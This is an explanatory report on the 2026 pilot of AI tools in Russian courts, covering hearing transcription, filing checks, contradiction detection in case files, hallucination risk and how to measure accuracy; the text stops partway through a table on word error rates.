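# The 2026 pilot of artificial intelligence in Russian courts

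## What Russia is testing, where and why

Courts in more than 20 Russian regions are testing artificial intelligence (AI) as an aid to judges and their staff. Igor Krasnov, the chairman of Russia's Supreme Court, described the pilot to the state news agency TASS, and Russian outlets carried his remarks on 24 October 2026. The tasks he has in mind are searching and analysing case law and the Supreme Court's legal positions (its interpretations of the law, which it expects lower courts to follow), finding contradictions and errors in court documents, and automating the written record of hearings. RT's *Краснов рассказал о тестировании моделей ИИ в судах десятков российских регионов* (2026) reports that he named four of the regions: Moscow, Moscow Region (the separately governed area around the capital), Amur Region in the Far East and Vologda Region in the north-west.

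He also said that specific tools are being tried out and will be put to use once they have been checked for reliability, while judges undergo compulsory training. In the remarks the outlets quoted, he did not say how reliable a tool must be or who is responsible for the checks. He gave more detail about the training the next day in an interview with the business daily Коммерсантъ. *Краснов рассказал о подготовке судей к работе в эпоху ИИ* (2026) describes practical classes at the Lebedev State University of Justice, where judges learn to find errors in legal positions that an AI system has proposed.

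Life.ru's *Искусственный интеллект начали тестировать в судах более 20 регионов России* (2026) reports the same TASS remarks in a slightly different tense, saying that the courts *plan* to use AI for documents, error searches and hearing records, and that AI will not decide cases. This difference between current and planned use recurs throughout the official account of the pilot, which often mentions tools that courts already use and tools that somebody intends to build in the same sentence.

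Nearly all public information about the pilot comes from Krasnov, other court officials or state media, including RT, RIA Novosti and the Vesti news site. Private outlets have also published interviews, but with the same officials.

### The courts and their caseload

Russia has two main branches of courts, the courts of general jurisdiction and the commercial courts. In the first branch, magistrates handle small civil claims, many administrative offences and minor crimes. District courts handle most other civil and criminal cases and hear appeals from the magistrates. Regional courts hear appeals from the district courts and try the most serious crimes. Above them are further appeal and cassation courts, each covering several regions. A cassation court reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not normally rehear the evidence. The commercial courts deal mainly with business disputes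 and bankruptcies. They are state courts, although their Russian name, *arbitrazh*, may suggest arbitration to English speakers. The Supreme Court heads both branches. It also issues general explanations of the law through its Plenum, the assembly of its judges, and many of the legal positions that Krasnov wants AI to search come from these explanations.

The argument for the project starts with magistrates' workload. They dealt with over 27 million cases in a year, about 490 a month each, according to Российская газета's *Верховный суд утвердил концепцию внедрения ИИ в судопроизводство* (2026), a 2 October article in the government's newspaper that draws on a St Petersburg daily. At 21 working days a month, that is 23 cases a day, or about twenty minutes per case. Many need no hearing, since a magistrate can, for example, order payment of an overdue utility bill on the papers alone. Much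 of the load is therefore paperwork, which software might plausibly lighten.

The figure of 490 comes from a speech Krasnov gave before President Vladimir Putin on 19 February 2026, published as *Доклад Председателя Верховного Суда на итоговом совещании за 2025 год* (Верховный суд РФ, 2026). It is the average for a magistrate "actually working". That qualification matters because more than 3,500 posts for magistrates and federal judges were vacant at the start of the year, so part of the overload comes from a shortage of people.

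The same speech shows the caseload falling for reasons unrelated to AI. Russian courts of all kinds decided over 34 million cases in 2025. Civil cases fell by almost 23 per cent, or 6.8 million, and administrative cases by 33 per cent, or 1.7 million. Krasnov partly attributed the decline to a new procedure, in force since November 2025, that lets the state collect tax debts from individuals without going to court. If magistrates have more time per case in 2027 than in 2025, this change may be a bigger reason than the use of language models.

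Officials also make an argument about quality. Some regions have developed what Российская газета calls *potochnoe pravosudie*, "conveyor" justice, in which deadlines and performance figures take priority over the substance of a case. Krasnov made a similar complaint in February, saying that a formal approach to mass categories of cases often results directly from overload, and that judges often rubber-stamp extensions of pre-trial detention even when the investigators' grounds have not changed for a year. He added that higher courts overturn or alter no more than 5 per cent of rulings, but that courts still take different legal positions in similar cases, sometimes plainly contradicting the Supreme Court.

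This last complaint leads to a different purpose for AI. In September Krasnov told a forum of BRICS chief justices that an important task for AI is to make judicial practice uniform, remove logical contradictions, avoid errors and make justice more predictable. РИА Новости's *Российские суды начали применять четыре разные модели ИИ, заявил Краснов* (2026) reported the speech from New Delhi.

Saving time and making rulings uniform are separate aims with different risks. A program that transcribes recordings saves secretaries time and affects the outcome of a case only if it gets the words wrong. A program that compares a judge's draft with the Supreme Court's positions is meant to influence what the judge writes. Saving time also does not by itself end conveyor justice. A court that handles its papers faster can give each case more attention or rush through more cases, depending on staffing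 and on the targets that court chairmen set.

### Language models and hallucinations

The models in the pilot that Krasnov has described most fully are large language models. A developer makes one by feeding a program an enormous quantity of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers until the program predicts well which fragment of text comes next. When a user then types a question, the model produces its answer one fragment at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of everything before it. The method works far better than this description suggests. Such models can summarise a contract, compare two witness statements and write fluent legal prose in Russian. (Turning speech into text is the job of speech recognition, a related but distinct technology, although a language model may tidy up the result.)

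The same method explains hallucination, the best-known fault, in which an AI system presents false content as fact. A likely continuation is not always true, and a model may produce a convincing answer even when it lacks the right information. In legal work, the standard example is a ruling that no court issued, with a plausible number, date and parties. Readers can catch this by looking the ruling up. A subtler form is a wrong summary of a real ruling, which readers can catch only by reading the ruling itself.

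The Supreme Court appears to take the risk of hallucinations seriously, since Российская газета reports that it has included them in a risk matrix. Yet *Логика судебного акта и галлюцинации ИИ* (2026), from the legal news agency RAPSI, summarised a Supreme Court judge's view at the end of October as being that AI in court work "will not hallucinate". That assurance seems unsupported, and the risk matrix a better guide to what judges should expect. Developers can make hallucinations rarer, for instance by having the model answer from documents found by a search, but the model can still misread those documents.

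### From Moscow's magistrates to 21 regions

Russian courts did not begin with language models. Moscow's magistrates went furthest with earlier tools, and Российская газета gives the order in which they arrived:

- 2019: audio and video recording of hearings
- 2020: a system for keeping track of fines
- 2021: a "constructor" for assembling court documents
- 2023: a voice assistant
- 2024: a system that prepares draft documents in administrative cases, and automatic declension of people's names, whose endings change in Russian with their role in the sentence

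The newspaper presents all of these as AI already at work in the courts, although a register of fines or a program that fills in templates needs no AI in the present sense. The 2024 drafting system most resembles the pilot. Through it, some Russian magistrates received drafts made by software well before the Supreme Court adopted a national plan for them.

In his February speech Krasnov still treated AI mostly as a prospect. He said that it could process large volumes of data and generate documents, and he told his staff and the Judicial Department, the body that administers the courts, to draw up a staged plan for digital services. By autumn a first group of ten regions had finished an experiment: St Petersburg, Karelia and the Amur, Vologda, Ulyanovsk, Irkutsk, Leningrad, Tambov, Belgorod and Moscow regions. Krasnov said that the pilot programmes freed secretaries from typing up audio recordings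 and let judges analyse cases quickly and check documents against the Supreme Court's legal positions. More than 6,900 hours of audio were transcribed.

Krasnov approved the plan, the AI Concept, by order on 3 September 2026. It covers the introduction of AI into court proceedings up to 2030, by which time the court wants more than 95 per cent of judges to use AI services regularly. Two days later, in New Delhi, he announced that four large language models were being tested in the regions. He said they were "intensively" learning from the Supreme Court's legal positions and from leading rulings on questions that concern citizens and business.

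A second stage began in early October, when Российская газета listed eleven additions:

- the republics of Udmurtia, Dagestan and Chuvashia
- the regions of Orenburg, Kemerovo, Ivanovo and Tyumen
- Altai Territory and Krasnodar Territory
- Crimea and Sevastopol, which Russia annexed in 2014 and which most states and the UN General Assembly regard as part of Ukraine

Russia claims 89 regions, including the annexed Ukrainian ones, and 21 of them are in the pilot. This count gives little indication of the pilot's scale, because a region may be listed whether all its courthouses take part or only one.

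It is unclear whether Moscow city is part of the pilot. It is not among the 21 documented regions, but Krasnov named it first on 24 October. He named Moscow Region separately, so he cannot simply have confused the two. All reports of his words trace back to one TASS interview, so their agreement confirms only the quotation. The city may have joined after the list came out, or he may have been counting the tools that Moscow's magistrates already had or those in the Supreme Court's own building in the capital. "More than 20" fits both 21 and 22 regions.

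### A timetable with two versions

Reports also differ somewhat on when all courts will have access to AI services. Российская газета says by the second quarter of 2027. In October, Krasnov told TASS only that it would happen in the "medium term", according to the Vesti report *Проработка моделей ИИ идет в судах уже более 20 регионов РФ* (Верпета, 2026). Vedomosti used the same phrase in its headline (Ведомости, *Краснов*, 2026).

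The second quarter of 2027 was then five to eight months away, sooner than "medium term" usually implies. Krasnov may have been speaking loosely or leaving himself room for delay. Neither report of the interview mentions a change to the Concept, so 2027 is probably still the formal target, though "medium term" suggests the court may not hold to it. The promise of "access" is also modest, because a court has access once its judges can log in, even if the tool works poorly or nobody uses it.

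CNews' *Через три года готовить судебные акты в российских судах будет ИИ* (2026), a technology press report that cites the news outlet RBC, gives a third version of the Concept's schedule. The court is to create a coordinating centre in the third quarter of 2026, audit how courts operate and select a solution. A pilot will begin in the first quarter of 2027, and the court will assess the first results against special metrics before expanding it. Every court will get access in the following quarter.

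On this schedule, the pilot has not started yet, but courts in ten regions have already transcribed thousands of hours of hearings, and testing of four language models has begun. The word "pilot" most likely refers both to the current trials of various tools and to a formal test in 2027 of whichever services the court selects. This is an inference that officials' published remarks neither confirm nor rule out. If it is correct, the results from the 21 regions may be for different software than the rest of the country receives. Even if national access came only at the end of June 2027, courts would have less than six months to run the formal pilot, measure its results and fix any problems.

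### Who is behind it, and which models

The Centre of Judicial Competences in AI, a new Supreme Court body headed by Denis Kunev, is responsible for carrying out the Concept. Krasnov told the New Delhi forum that the Centre would also identify good practice and work with universities and the technology industry. The Judicial Department is also involved because it administers the courts below the Supreme Court.

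The company most visible around the project is Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned and develops its own AI under the name Sber. On 28 October its corporate university hosted a session on the practical use of AI. According to Верховный суд РФ, the Supreme Court's website, attendees included Krasnov and the bank's chief executive, German Gref, as well as officials of the Judicial Department and heads of lower courts. Kunev spoke about introducing AI into court proceedings. Sber's specialists explained how public bodies use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The court staff then tried AI products on work tasks, but the website does not name the products.

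Sber also runs AI Journey, the annual conference where the Supreme Court showed its own developments. РАПСИ's *ВС представил разработки по внедрению ИИ в судопроизводство* (2026) carried the court's account on 1 December. The court's stand showed AI that helps citizens apply to the courts, and prototypes for working with case materials, searching and analysing the Supreme Court's legal positions, and automating laborious routine work.

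In New Delhi, Krasnov did not name the four models or their suppliers. On 29 September he told Azerbaijan's prosecutor general that the Supreme Court itself uses five large language models, but РАПСИ's *Краснов* (2026) does not name those either. The five may or may not include the four in the regional pilot. The four are probably Russian, since Тюлюбаева's *Судьям помогут нейросети* (2026) reports that the pilot will become part of Digital Justice, a planned national platform that is to run on domestic AI. Sber's GigaChat, a family of Russian-language models, is an obvious candidate because the bank has worked closely with the court. But a training session and a conference stand do not show that Sber supplies the models, and other Russian companies, including Yandex, make language models too.

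The missing model names make the pilot hard to assess from outside. Models differ widely in how often they invent sources and how well they handle long documents, and a new version can behave differently from the last. If independent lawyers knew the name and version number, they could put the same questions to the same model and count its mistakes instead of relying on the court's account.

Krasnov's remark that the models are learning from legal positions is also ambiguous. It could mean that engineers are training the models on those texts, or that the models look the texts up when someone asks a question. In the first case, an outdated position can remain in the model until engineers retrain it. In the second, replacing a document in the database removes the old text, though the model may still misread the new one.

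### Tools in use and tools on the drawing board

Public statements as of early December 2026 indicate that several of the tools officials mention are still only planned or under study. On 29 October Kunev said that AI will help applicants prepare their documents correctly and will point out to judges the contradictions in the materials of large cases, according to РАПСИ's *Нейросети дадут подсказки истцам и укажут на противоречия документов* (2026). Krasnov says in an interview in Коммерсантъ's *Краснов рассказал, как ИИ может помогать судьям* (2026) that the Supreme Court is studying whether it can use agent systems safely.

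| Tool | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow magistrates' tools for recordings, fines and documents | In use, launched between 2019 and 2024 | Российская газета |
| Transcription of hearings | In trial use, with over 6,900 hours from the first ten regions | Российская газета |
| Checking court documents against the Supreme Court's legal positions | In trial use according to Krasnov, who gives no volume | Российская газета |
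| Language models inside the Supreme Court | Five in use, for unstated purposes | РАПСИ |
| Search and analysis of legal positions | On trial according to Krasnov in October; prototypes on show by 1 December | RT, РАПСИ |
| Finding contradictions in large case files | On Krasnov's list for the pilot in October, but still in the future tense for Kunev five days later | RT, РАПСИ |
| Help for people who bring a case | Planned, with a demonstration by 1 December | РАПСИ, РАПСИ |
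| Drafts of final decisions | A possible future use | РАПСИ |
| Agent systems | Under study | Коммерсантъ |

Transcription is the only part of the pilot with a reported figure, and it is modest. The total is 6,900 hours across ten regions, an average of 690 each, over a period that Российская газета does not state. The figure measures how much was transcribed, not how accurately, and secretaries would have gained little if they had to correct every page.

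## Checking filings and finding contradictions in case files

Kunev, the head of the Supreme Court's AI centre, set out plans at the Kazan Digital Week forum for two tools that would work on a case's documents before the hearing. One would check that the papers are complete when a person files a claim. The other, for large case files, would summarise the parties' arguments and look for statements that conflict. According to РАПСИ, the system he said was already being tested in 21 regions is a different one, which recognises speech and drafts hearing records. Krasnov's remarks about the first ten regions suggest that some courts may have an early version of the case-file tool, but neither man has given a figure for its use.

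### Checks at filing

A Russian court can return a claim or put it on hold for purely formal reasons, such as a missing document, the wrong choice of court or too small a fee. The applicant loses time, and court staff have to handle the same claim twice. The planned service will prompt applicants to correct a claim as they prepare it, before it reaches the court. Kunev's example is a claim for money that lacks proof that the claimant sent the debtor a formal demand. The service would point out the gap, check the fee and suggest that the applicant recheck which court has jurisdiction. According to Life.ru's *ИИ для 95% судей* (2026), the AI Concept also calls for software to determine the category of each dispute and organize incoming material.

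Much of this work needs no language model. For example, the fee for a money claim depends on the sum claimed, according to a fixed scale. If the scale were 4,000 roubles for the first 100,000 and 3 per cent of anything above that (invented figures), the fee for a claim of 250,000 roubles would be 8,500. If the claimant had paid only 7,500, a program could report a shortfall of 1,000. Such a rule gives the same result every time, and if the result is wrong, an engineer can find the faulty line of code.

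Kunev's example is harder to automate than it looks. Russian law requires a demand before some kinds of claim, including most claims for contract debts in the commercial courts, but not before others. A program can look up the requirement in a table if it has classified the claim correctly. A simple rule can then check whether the applicant uploaded a file under "proof of demand". But a person or a program has to read the file to establish that it is a postal receipt, and that the letter went to this debtor and concerned this debt. A language model can help with this, although it may misread the file.

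Some of the service's mistakes would be easier to detect than others. If the service overlooks a missing paper, the court later returns the claim, and officials can count the returns. If it asks for a paper that the law does not require, some applicants will get it, while others may give up without the court ever learning of them. The court could measure this second error by running the service on old claims that judges accepted and counting the unnecessary requests.

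Российская газета reports that AI will help citizens draft applications and assess the prospects of their case. Kunev's examples all concerned formalities, but assessing a case's prospects goes well beyond them. A pessimistic estimate from the court's own service might persuade someone with a sound claim not to file it.

AI also has limits in handling court payment orders, which magistrates issue on the papers alone. Афанасьев and Кружалова (2025), in *Искусственный интеллект в приказном производстве*, point out that the court must first check that the papers reveal no dispute about the creditor's right. They doubt that AI can do this in every case, because it would need a separate algorithm for each set of data. That objection applies more to older programs trained for a single task than to current language models, which can usually tell from a debtor's letter that the debtor contests a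 bill. But the creditor supplies the papers and may leave out the letter, and then no program can use it to find the dispute. Афанасьев and Кружалова argue that if AI does not check for a dispute, the law must set strict liability for supplying false information.

Filings may also contain errors made by AI. Некрасова (2026) writes in *Правосудие в один клик*, an article for the legal information company Garant, that parties have long been using chatbots to prepare their legal positions, and mentions case law that their representatives generated with AI. A completeness check would pass a claim based on an invented ruling if all the required papers were included.

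### From a pile of paper to an alert

Kunev's second tool is for cases so large that a judge cannot quickly reconstruct the order of events or compare what the parties say. It would summarize the arguments and search for contradictions, always citing the relevant documents and passages. For example, if two documents gave different dates for the performance of an obligation, the system would point out the difference to the judge, who alone would decide what it means for the dispute. According to Life.ru, the system should also be able to build a chronology.

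Officials have not published the tool's design. A system with these functions would normally work through five steps:

1. Staff scan the paper documents, and text-recognition software turns each image into letters and numbers. Documents that arrive as electronic text skip this step.
2. The software splits the file into separate documents and then into passages, keeping a note of the page from which each passage comes. It also has to work out what each document is, since a contract and a complaint about that contract carry different weight.
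3. It extracts names, dates, sums and obligations. From "the Supplier shall deliver the goods by 1 March" it might record the supplier, delivery and the date.
4. It compares statements about the same matter. If a later letter refers to delivery by 1 April, the two dates do not match.
5. It writes an alert and links it to both passages, so that the judge can open the originals.

Афанасьев and Кружалова note that scanning a document does not fill in the data fields that a program needs, and that court staff would have to check the entries against the paper, which would take up some of the time saved. A language model can now fill in many of those fields, but someone still has to check them where an error would matter. The two scholars see full electronic filing as the solution, but object that it would put people without digital skills at a disadvantage.

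*Концепция цифровой трансформации судебной системы* (Верховный суд РФ, 2026), a separate Supreme Court plan that Krasnov approved on 13 November, foresees courts handling cases "mainly" in electronic form by 2030. Российская газета reports that district courts issued more than half of their writs of execution, the documents that bailiffs enforce, electronically in the first half of 2026. Courts write those documents themselves, but evidence comes from outside, and an applicant may still upload a crooked photograph of a handwritten receipt.

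A file with 2,000 statements contains almost two million pairs to compare (2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2). Even if a tool wrongly flagged only one harmless pair in a hundred, the judge would receive nearly 20,000 false alerts. Developers therefore make the software first select likely pairs, such as statements about the same payment or meeting. However, the software misses any contradiction in the pairs it doesn't select. This can easily happen when one document refers to "the Supplier" and another uses the director's surname.

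Fixed rules can handle part of the comparison once the facts are in a table. The rest depends on meaning:

| Check | Fixed rules can | A language model is needed to |
|---|---|---|
| Court fee | Calculate the fee and compare it with the payment | Find the sum claimed in a badly organised claim |
| Attachments | Compare the uploaded files with a list | Tell whether a file is what its label states |
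| Jurisdiction | Match an address and a type of claim to a court | Notice a contract clause that names another court |
| Dates and sums | Detect that two values differ | Judge whether both values describe the same event |
| Witness accounts | Very little | Recognise that "I was at home all evening" conflicts with a shop receipt from 8 p.m. |
| Summary of arguments | List the documents each side filed | Write the summary |

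A sensible design would use rules wherever they are enough, because staff can test and fix them more easily. Official statements may well use "AI" for both kinds of program.

Ананьева (2026), in *Более 95% судей в России будут использовать ИИ как инструмент для работы*, reports for the state news site Vesti that the AI Concept calls for neural networks to "analyse evidence" as well as find contradictions. That phrase could cover much more than the factual discrepancy in Kunev's example, where two documents give different dates. It could include judging one document more credible than the other, which would be an assessment of evidence. According to Life.ru, Krasnov does not want a neural network to make such assessments on its own.

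### How the tools fail

Poor scans cause errors from the start. If a stamp covers part of a date, the software may read 13 March as 18 March. This can create a false conflict, which the judge will notice on opening the page if the alert links to the page image and not just to the recognised text. The same misreading can also make two different dates look identical, so the judge gets no alert. Staff could catch some of these cases by comparing a random sample of pages with the recognised text, and the software can mark characters it read with low confidence.

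Software can miss passages in long files. Some language models can take in hundreds of pages at once, but they do not use every page equally well, and a case of many volumes may still exceed their limit. If the software processes a file in parts, it may never compare page 12 with page 840. Here too, the user gets no warning that something was missed. The omission might come to light at the hearing, when the opposing lawyer mentions page 840, or on appeal, or not at all. A list of the pages processed would at least reveal whole documents that the software skipped.

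Other conflicts are only apparent. A contract may set delivery for 1 March and a supplementary agreement may move it to 1 April, or one document may give the date the seller sent the goods and another the date the buyer received them. A judge who knows the file can dismiss such an alert in seconds, but after dismissing thirty in a row, the judge will probably check the next one less carefully. Courts could track the share of alerts that judges dismiss, although a high share might mean either that the alerts are poor or that judges are rushing.

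The most serious failure may be a summary that leaves out an argument. Russian courts apply the limitation period, the time limit for bringing a claim, only if a party asks them to. A defendant might ask in one sentence on the ninth page of a reply, and the summary might cover only the dispute over the quality of the goods. Every sentence of the summary would be true and correctly referenced, but the argument that could decide the case would be missing. A judge who relies on the summary might overlook it, and the defendant would find out from the ruling. If the parties could read the summary before the hearing, they would notice the omission sooner, because each knows its own arguments. Kunev presented the summaries as a tool for the judge and did not mention showing them to the parties.

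Kunev's rule that alerts must cite a document and a passage is a good one because it makes a false alarm quick to check. But it doesn't help anyone find a contradiction that the tool missed or an argument that the summary dropped. According to РАПСИ, he has also promised checks that the documents an AI cites exist and that it reports their content accurately. These would catch inventions and distortions, but not omissions.

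### Tests on legal documents

Testing contradiction detection requires documents in which the contradictions are already known. Real case files rarely come with a list of them, so test designers often plant the errors themselves. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) did this with contracts. It used language models playing assigned roles to generate inconsistencies, and a system that looks up source texts to validate them. It then tested how well leading models could find and explain the flaws, and whether the results changed with the wording of the request. This matters in a court system where thousands of judges will word their requests differently.

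In November 2025, *Better Call CLAUSE* reported that the models it tested had "significant gaps" in both finding and explaining subtle inconsistencies, and concluded that they lacked the consistency that high-stakes legal work requires. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about the best ones available now. The unnamed domestic models that Russian courts plan to use may still have these gaps. The type of error probably matters more than the date of the test. Kunev's example, a direct contradiction between two numbers, is easier to detect than the inconsistencies tested in the paper.

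*When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a test from October, is closer to checking a summary. It contains more than 3,000 claims drawn from recent appeal court opinions, each labelled "supported" if the source text backs it, "refuted" if the text contradicts it, or "not found" if the text does neither. The researchers wrote the claims to mislead while sounding like normal legal prose, and the models have to judge them against long documents. One error they have in mind is attributing a legal standard to the wrong case, which reads well but can change the analysis.

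A Russian court could use the same method on its own summaries. Staff would break a summary into single claims and look for each one in the file. The label "not found" would be especially useful because it catches statements that the model made up but that contradict nothing in the file. The method would not find arguments that the summary left out, because it checks only what the summary contains. To find those, staff would have to list every argument in the parties' submissions and check that each appears in the summary. That takes longer because somebody has to read the submissions in full.

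The contracts and published opinions used in the two tests are tidier than Russian case files, which contain faint photocopies, handwritten notes and documents that amend one another. A model that does badly on the tests is unlikely to do better on a scanned case file, but a good result would not show that it can handle one.

### Recall and precision

It takes two measures to describe how well a tool finds contradictions. Recall is the share of the real contradictions that it finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real contradictions. If precision is low, the judge wastes time checking false alerts.

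Recall and precision can differ widely. In an invented example, a tool compares 1,000 pairs of statements from a case file, of which five are real contradictions. The tool is right 90 per cent of the time on both contradictory and consistent pairs. It finds an average of 4.5 of the five contradictions, so its recall is 90 per cent. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 995 pairs, which makes about 100 false alarms. The judge receives about 104 alerts, of which 4 or 5 are real, so precision is about 4 per cent.

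The tool has not become worse at any point in this calculation. Real contradictions are simply rare, and a small error rate on a large number of harmless pairs produces many mistakes. If contradictions were more common, the same tool would look far better:

| Real contradictions per 1,000 pairs | Found, on average | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
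| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Results from any test with many planted errors call for caution. A supplier could test its tool on material that is half contradictions, truthfully report 90 per cent precision, and then deliver a product whose alerts are nearly all false in ordinary files, where contradictions are much rarer.

In the first row of the table, with recall still at 90 per cent, half of the alerts would be real only if the tool wrongly flagged no more than 4 or 5 of the 995 harmless pairs, which means being right on more than 99.5 per cent of them. Developers can reduce false alerts by making the tool flag a pair only when signs of conflict are strong, but it will then usually miss more real contradictions. They can also rank the alerts so that the judge sees the most likely contradictions first.

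Whether a precision of 4 per cent is acceptable depends on the case. At one minute per alert, the judge in the example needs an hour and three quarters to find four or five contradictions. That could be worthwhile in a bankruptcy with dozens of volumes, but a magistrate with twenty minutes per case would not have time to open all the alerts.

The AI Concept aims for more than 90 per cent accuracy in analysing evidence and detecting contradictions by 2030, according to Парламентская газета's *Верховный суд* (2026). The newspaper does not define accuracy, and the figure means little without a definition. If accuracy is the share of all pairs that the tool judges correctly, a program that never raises an alert would score 99.5 per cent in the example above, because it would be right about the 995 harmless pairs and wrong about only five. The Russian word in the target, *tochnost*, ordinarily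 means accuracy, but machine learning specialists also use it for precision, the share of alerts that are correct. They call recall *polnota*, "completeness". If the target refers to precision, a tool that raised only ten alerts in an entire case file, all of them correct, would score 100 per cent even if it had missed forty other contradictions.

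## Turning hearing recordings into written records

A court secretary turns what witnesses and lawyers say at a hearing into the official record. Speech recognition software could do much of the typing, but it could also introduce new kinds of error into a document that higher courts rely on.

### Why the record matters

Russian law counts the record of a criminal trial as evidence in its own right. Хомякова (2025) explains in *Протокол судебного заседания как доказательство по уголовному делу* that the record covers who attended, what witnesses said, what the parties asked for and what the court decided. The case file usually contains witnesses' statements to investigators, but only the trial record preserves the closing speeches and the defendant's last word in writing.

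Appeal judges were not at the original hearing, so they depend on the record to learn what happened. They generally listen to the audio only if something in the written record makes them doubt its accuracy, according to Карая and Кудрявцева (2023) in *Замечания на аудиопротокол судебного заседания в уголовном судопроизводстве*. An error that reads smoothly is therefore especially dangerous, because it gives them no reason to check the audio.

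In 2024 a court in Dalnegorsk, in the Far East, quashed a magistrate's verdict because of discrepancies between the recording of the trial and the written record. The appeal court played the recording and heard the defence lawyer point out that a witness who had not yet testified was sitting in the courtroom. The written record left this out. The court found other discrepancies too and concluded that the case had no proper record. Хомякова contrasts this with a case in Nizhny Novgorod Region the same month, in which the record lacked the text of the defendant's closing speech and only noted that a copy was attached. The appeal court listened to the audio, confirmed that the defendant had spoken and accepted the record as it was.

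### The current rules

In criminal cases, the procedural code sets short deadlines, which Хомякова and Карая и Кудрявцева describe as follows:

| Step | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a full and correct record | Court secretary | During the hearing |
| Completing and signing the record | Secretary and presiding judge | Three days |
| Objecting to the record or the audio | Parties | Three days after studying them |
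| Ruling on objections to the audio | Presiding judge | Two days after receiving them |

The judge who heard the case rules on the objections. Both the objections and the ruling go into the file with the record, so a higher court can see what a party disputed even if the judge rejected the objection.

Since 1 September 2019, criminal courts of first instance and appeal have had to make an audio recording alongside the written record, except in closed hearings, such as those held to protect state secrets. Software cannot transcribe a hearing without a recording, so the secretary has to produce the written record manually.

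The rules differ outside criminal cases. Гейнбихнер (2015), in *Проблемы обжалования протокола судебного заседания в гражданском процессе*, wrote that objections in civil cases had to be filed within five days of the signing of the record. In the commercial courts, Хомякова writes, the audio has in effect replaced the written record, which has shrunk to a few formal details such as the date and the participants. Automatic transcription would therefore save those courts less work than it would save criminal courts. Эрзин (2023), in *Протокол в цивилистическом процессе*, opposes relying on audio alone in civil proceedings but thinks a return to written records alone is impossible.

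A bill that the Supreme Court drafted in June 2026 would have the judge's assistant, instead of the secretary, keep the hearing record and supervise the recording equipment when the presiding judge tells them to. What appears to be the same bill passed its first reading in the State Duma on 25 November, РАПСИ reports.

Software can shorten the wait for a draft, but it can't ensure that the judge signs on time, and courts do not always enforce the signing deadline. In one case that Хомякова describes, the judge signed part of the record almost two years after the verdict, and the Supreme Court let the conviction stand.

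### From sound to a draft record

Transcription software cannot recover words that the microphones did not capture. Karaya and Kudryavtseva write that faults in court recording systems are quite common, including gaps and unintelligible speech. Staff can find gaps by checking the length of the file and listening to short samples before everyone leaves. It also helps if each participant has a separate microphone and the system saves each one as a separate track.

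To recognise speech, a program cuts the sound into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how strong it is at different pitches. A neural network then estimates which letters or pieces of words most probably produced those measurements. It also uses context. The Russian words for fifteen (*pyatnadtsat*) and fifty (*pyatdesyat*) can sound alike in hurried speech, and the rest of the sentence may show which is more likely. But context can also lead the program to replace a rare surname with a common one, or a surprising answer with a more usual one, and the transcript will still read normally.

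The software must also work out who is speaking, a task called diarisation. It converts short stretches of speech into sets of numbers that describe how the voice sounds, groups similar stretches together and labels the groups "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on. A person or another program then matches the labels to names. Short answers are difficult because they contain little sound. If a defence lawyer interrupts a question to the defendant with "No", the software may attribute the answer to the defendant. The secretary would notice the error at once if the text appeared during the hearing, but three days later might not remember who spoke.

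Speech has no commas, so the software has to infer them from pauses and meaning. A misplaced comma can reverse what a sentence means. The phrase *kaznit nelzya pomilovat*, which Russians learn at school, means "execute, do not pardon" with a comma after the first word and "do not execute, pardon" with a comma after the second.

A hearing record requires more than a perfect transcript. As Хомякова points out, the secretary gives each speaker's name and role in the case, identifies the rulings that the court makes on the spot and describes events in legal terms, such as "the court examines the physical evidence". Audio also doesn't capture silent gestures, such as a witness pointing at the defendant. A language model can put the transcript into the required form, but it may also change "I think it was him" to "it was him". The secretary could find such an editing error only by comparing the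 draft with the transcript or the audio.

Finally, a person corrects the draft and signs it. Хомякова suggests showing the recognised text on screen during the hearing to the secretary, who could correct it and add anything that happened without words. The AI Concept seems to support a similar approach. According to Парламентская газета, it provides for AI to keep the record in the courtroom and for the judge to verify what AI produces. Correcting the text live helps because the secretary has just heard the words. But a secretary who is fixing one sentence may miss the next, so the court would still need to check the draft against the recording.

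### What the trials have shown

In 2017, according to Karaya and Kudryavtseva, the Judicial Department first tested software that turns speech into a written record. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Russia* (2026), a survey of AI in criminal justice, describes a 2024 test of such software in 230 magistrates' court districts in Rostov Region. It also reports that courts in Bashkortostan, Tatarstan and the Vladimir and Irkutsk regions use transcription tools. In a separate project in Sakhalin Region, software is to transcribe the audio, highlight the main points and produce a record, which the secretary and the magistrate will check.

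The ten regions in the first stage of the national pilot have been testing a system called UNICA-AI since 6 May 2026, as Piter.TV reports in *В судах Петербурга начали тестировать искусственный интеллект для подготовки протоколов* (2026), citing the newspaper Деловой Петербург. The name does not identify the speech recogniser or language model the system uses. In June, Krasnov said only that the programs being tested were Russian-made, according to РАПСИ.

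Российская газета reports 6,900 hours of audio for these regions. If the courts transcribed all of it between 6 May and the start of October, that is about 32 hours per region per week, which one busy courtroom might produce. The total is large enough for a serious test of accuracy, if somebody has compared a good sample of the transcripts with the audio, but it is very small compared with the work of whole regions.

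Kunev told Kazan Digital Week that work on the record will take minutes instead of hours, according to РАПСИ. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports a more modest figure from the head of the St Petersburg courts' press service, who said that the software recognises a recording almost instantly and that preparation falls from around an hour to 15–20 minutes if a basic "skeleton" of the record already exists. That saving of between two thirds and three quarters would be very useful if it held up across many hearings, but it excludes the time spent on the skeleton, and the Institute does not report how long the hearings were.

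A secretary who finishes the record of a one-hour hearing in 15 minutes has not replayed the whole recording at normal speed. This may be acceptable if the secretary followed the text live or knows which passages to replay. Otherwise, some of the time saved comes from not fully checking the text against the recording.

None of these accounts gives an error rate. Piter.TV reports that St Petersburg's court system is satisfied with the quality of UNICA-AI and has sent its first conclusions to the Judicial Department, so the department may have unpublished figures.

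### Why a low error rate can mislead

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. A person first makes a careful transcript of a recording. The tester then compares the software's version with it, counts the wrong words, missing words and added words, and divides the total by the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (wrong + missing + added) ÷ words spoken

In an invented example, a witness speaks 1,000 words and two programs transcribe them:

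| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 12 | 10 |
| Missing words | 6 | 65 |
| Added words | 2 | 5 |
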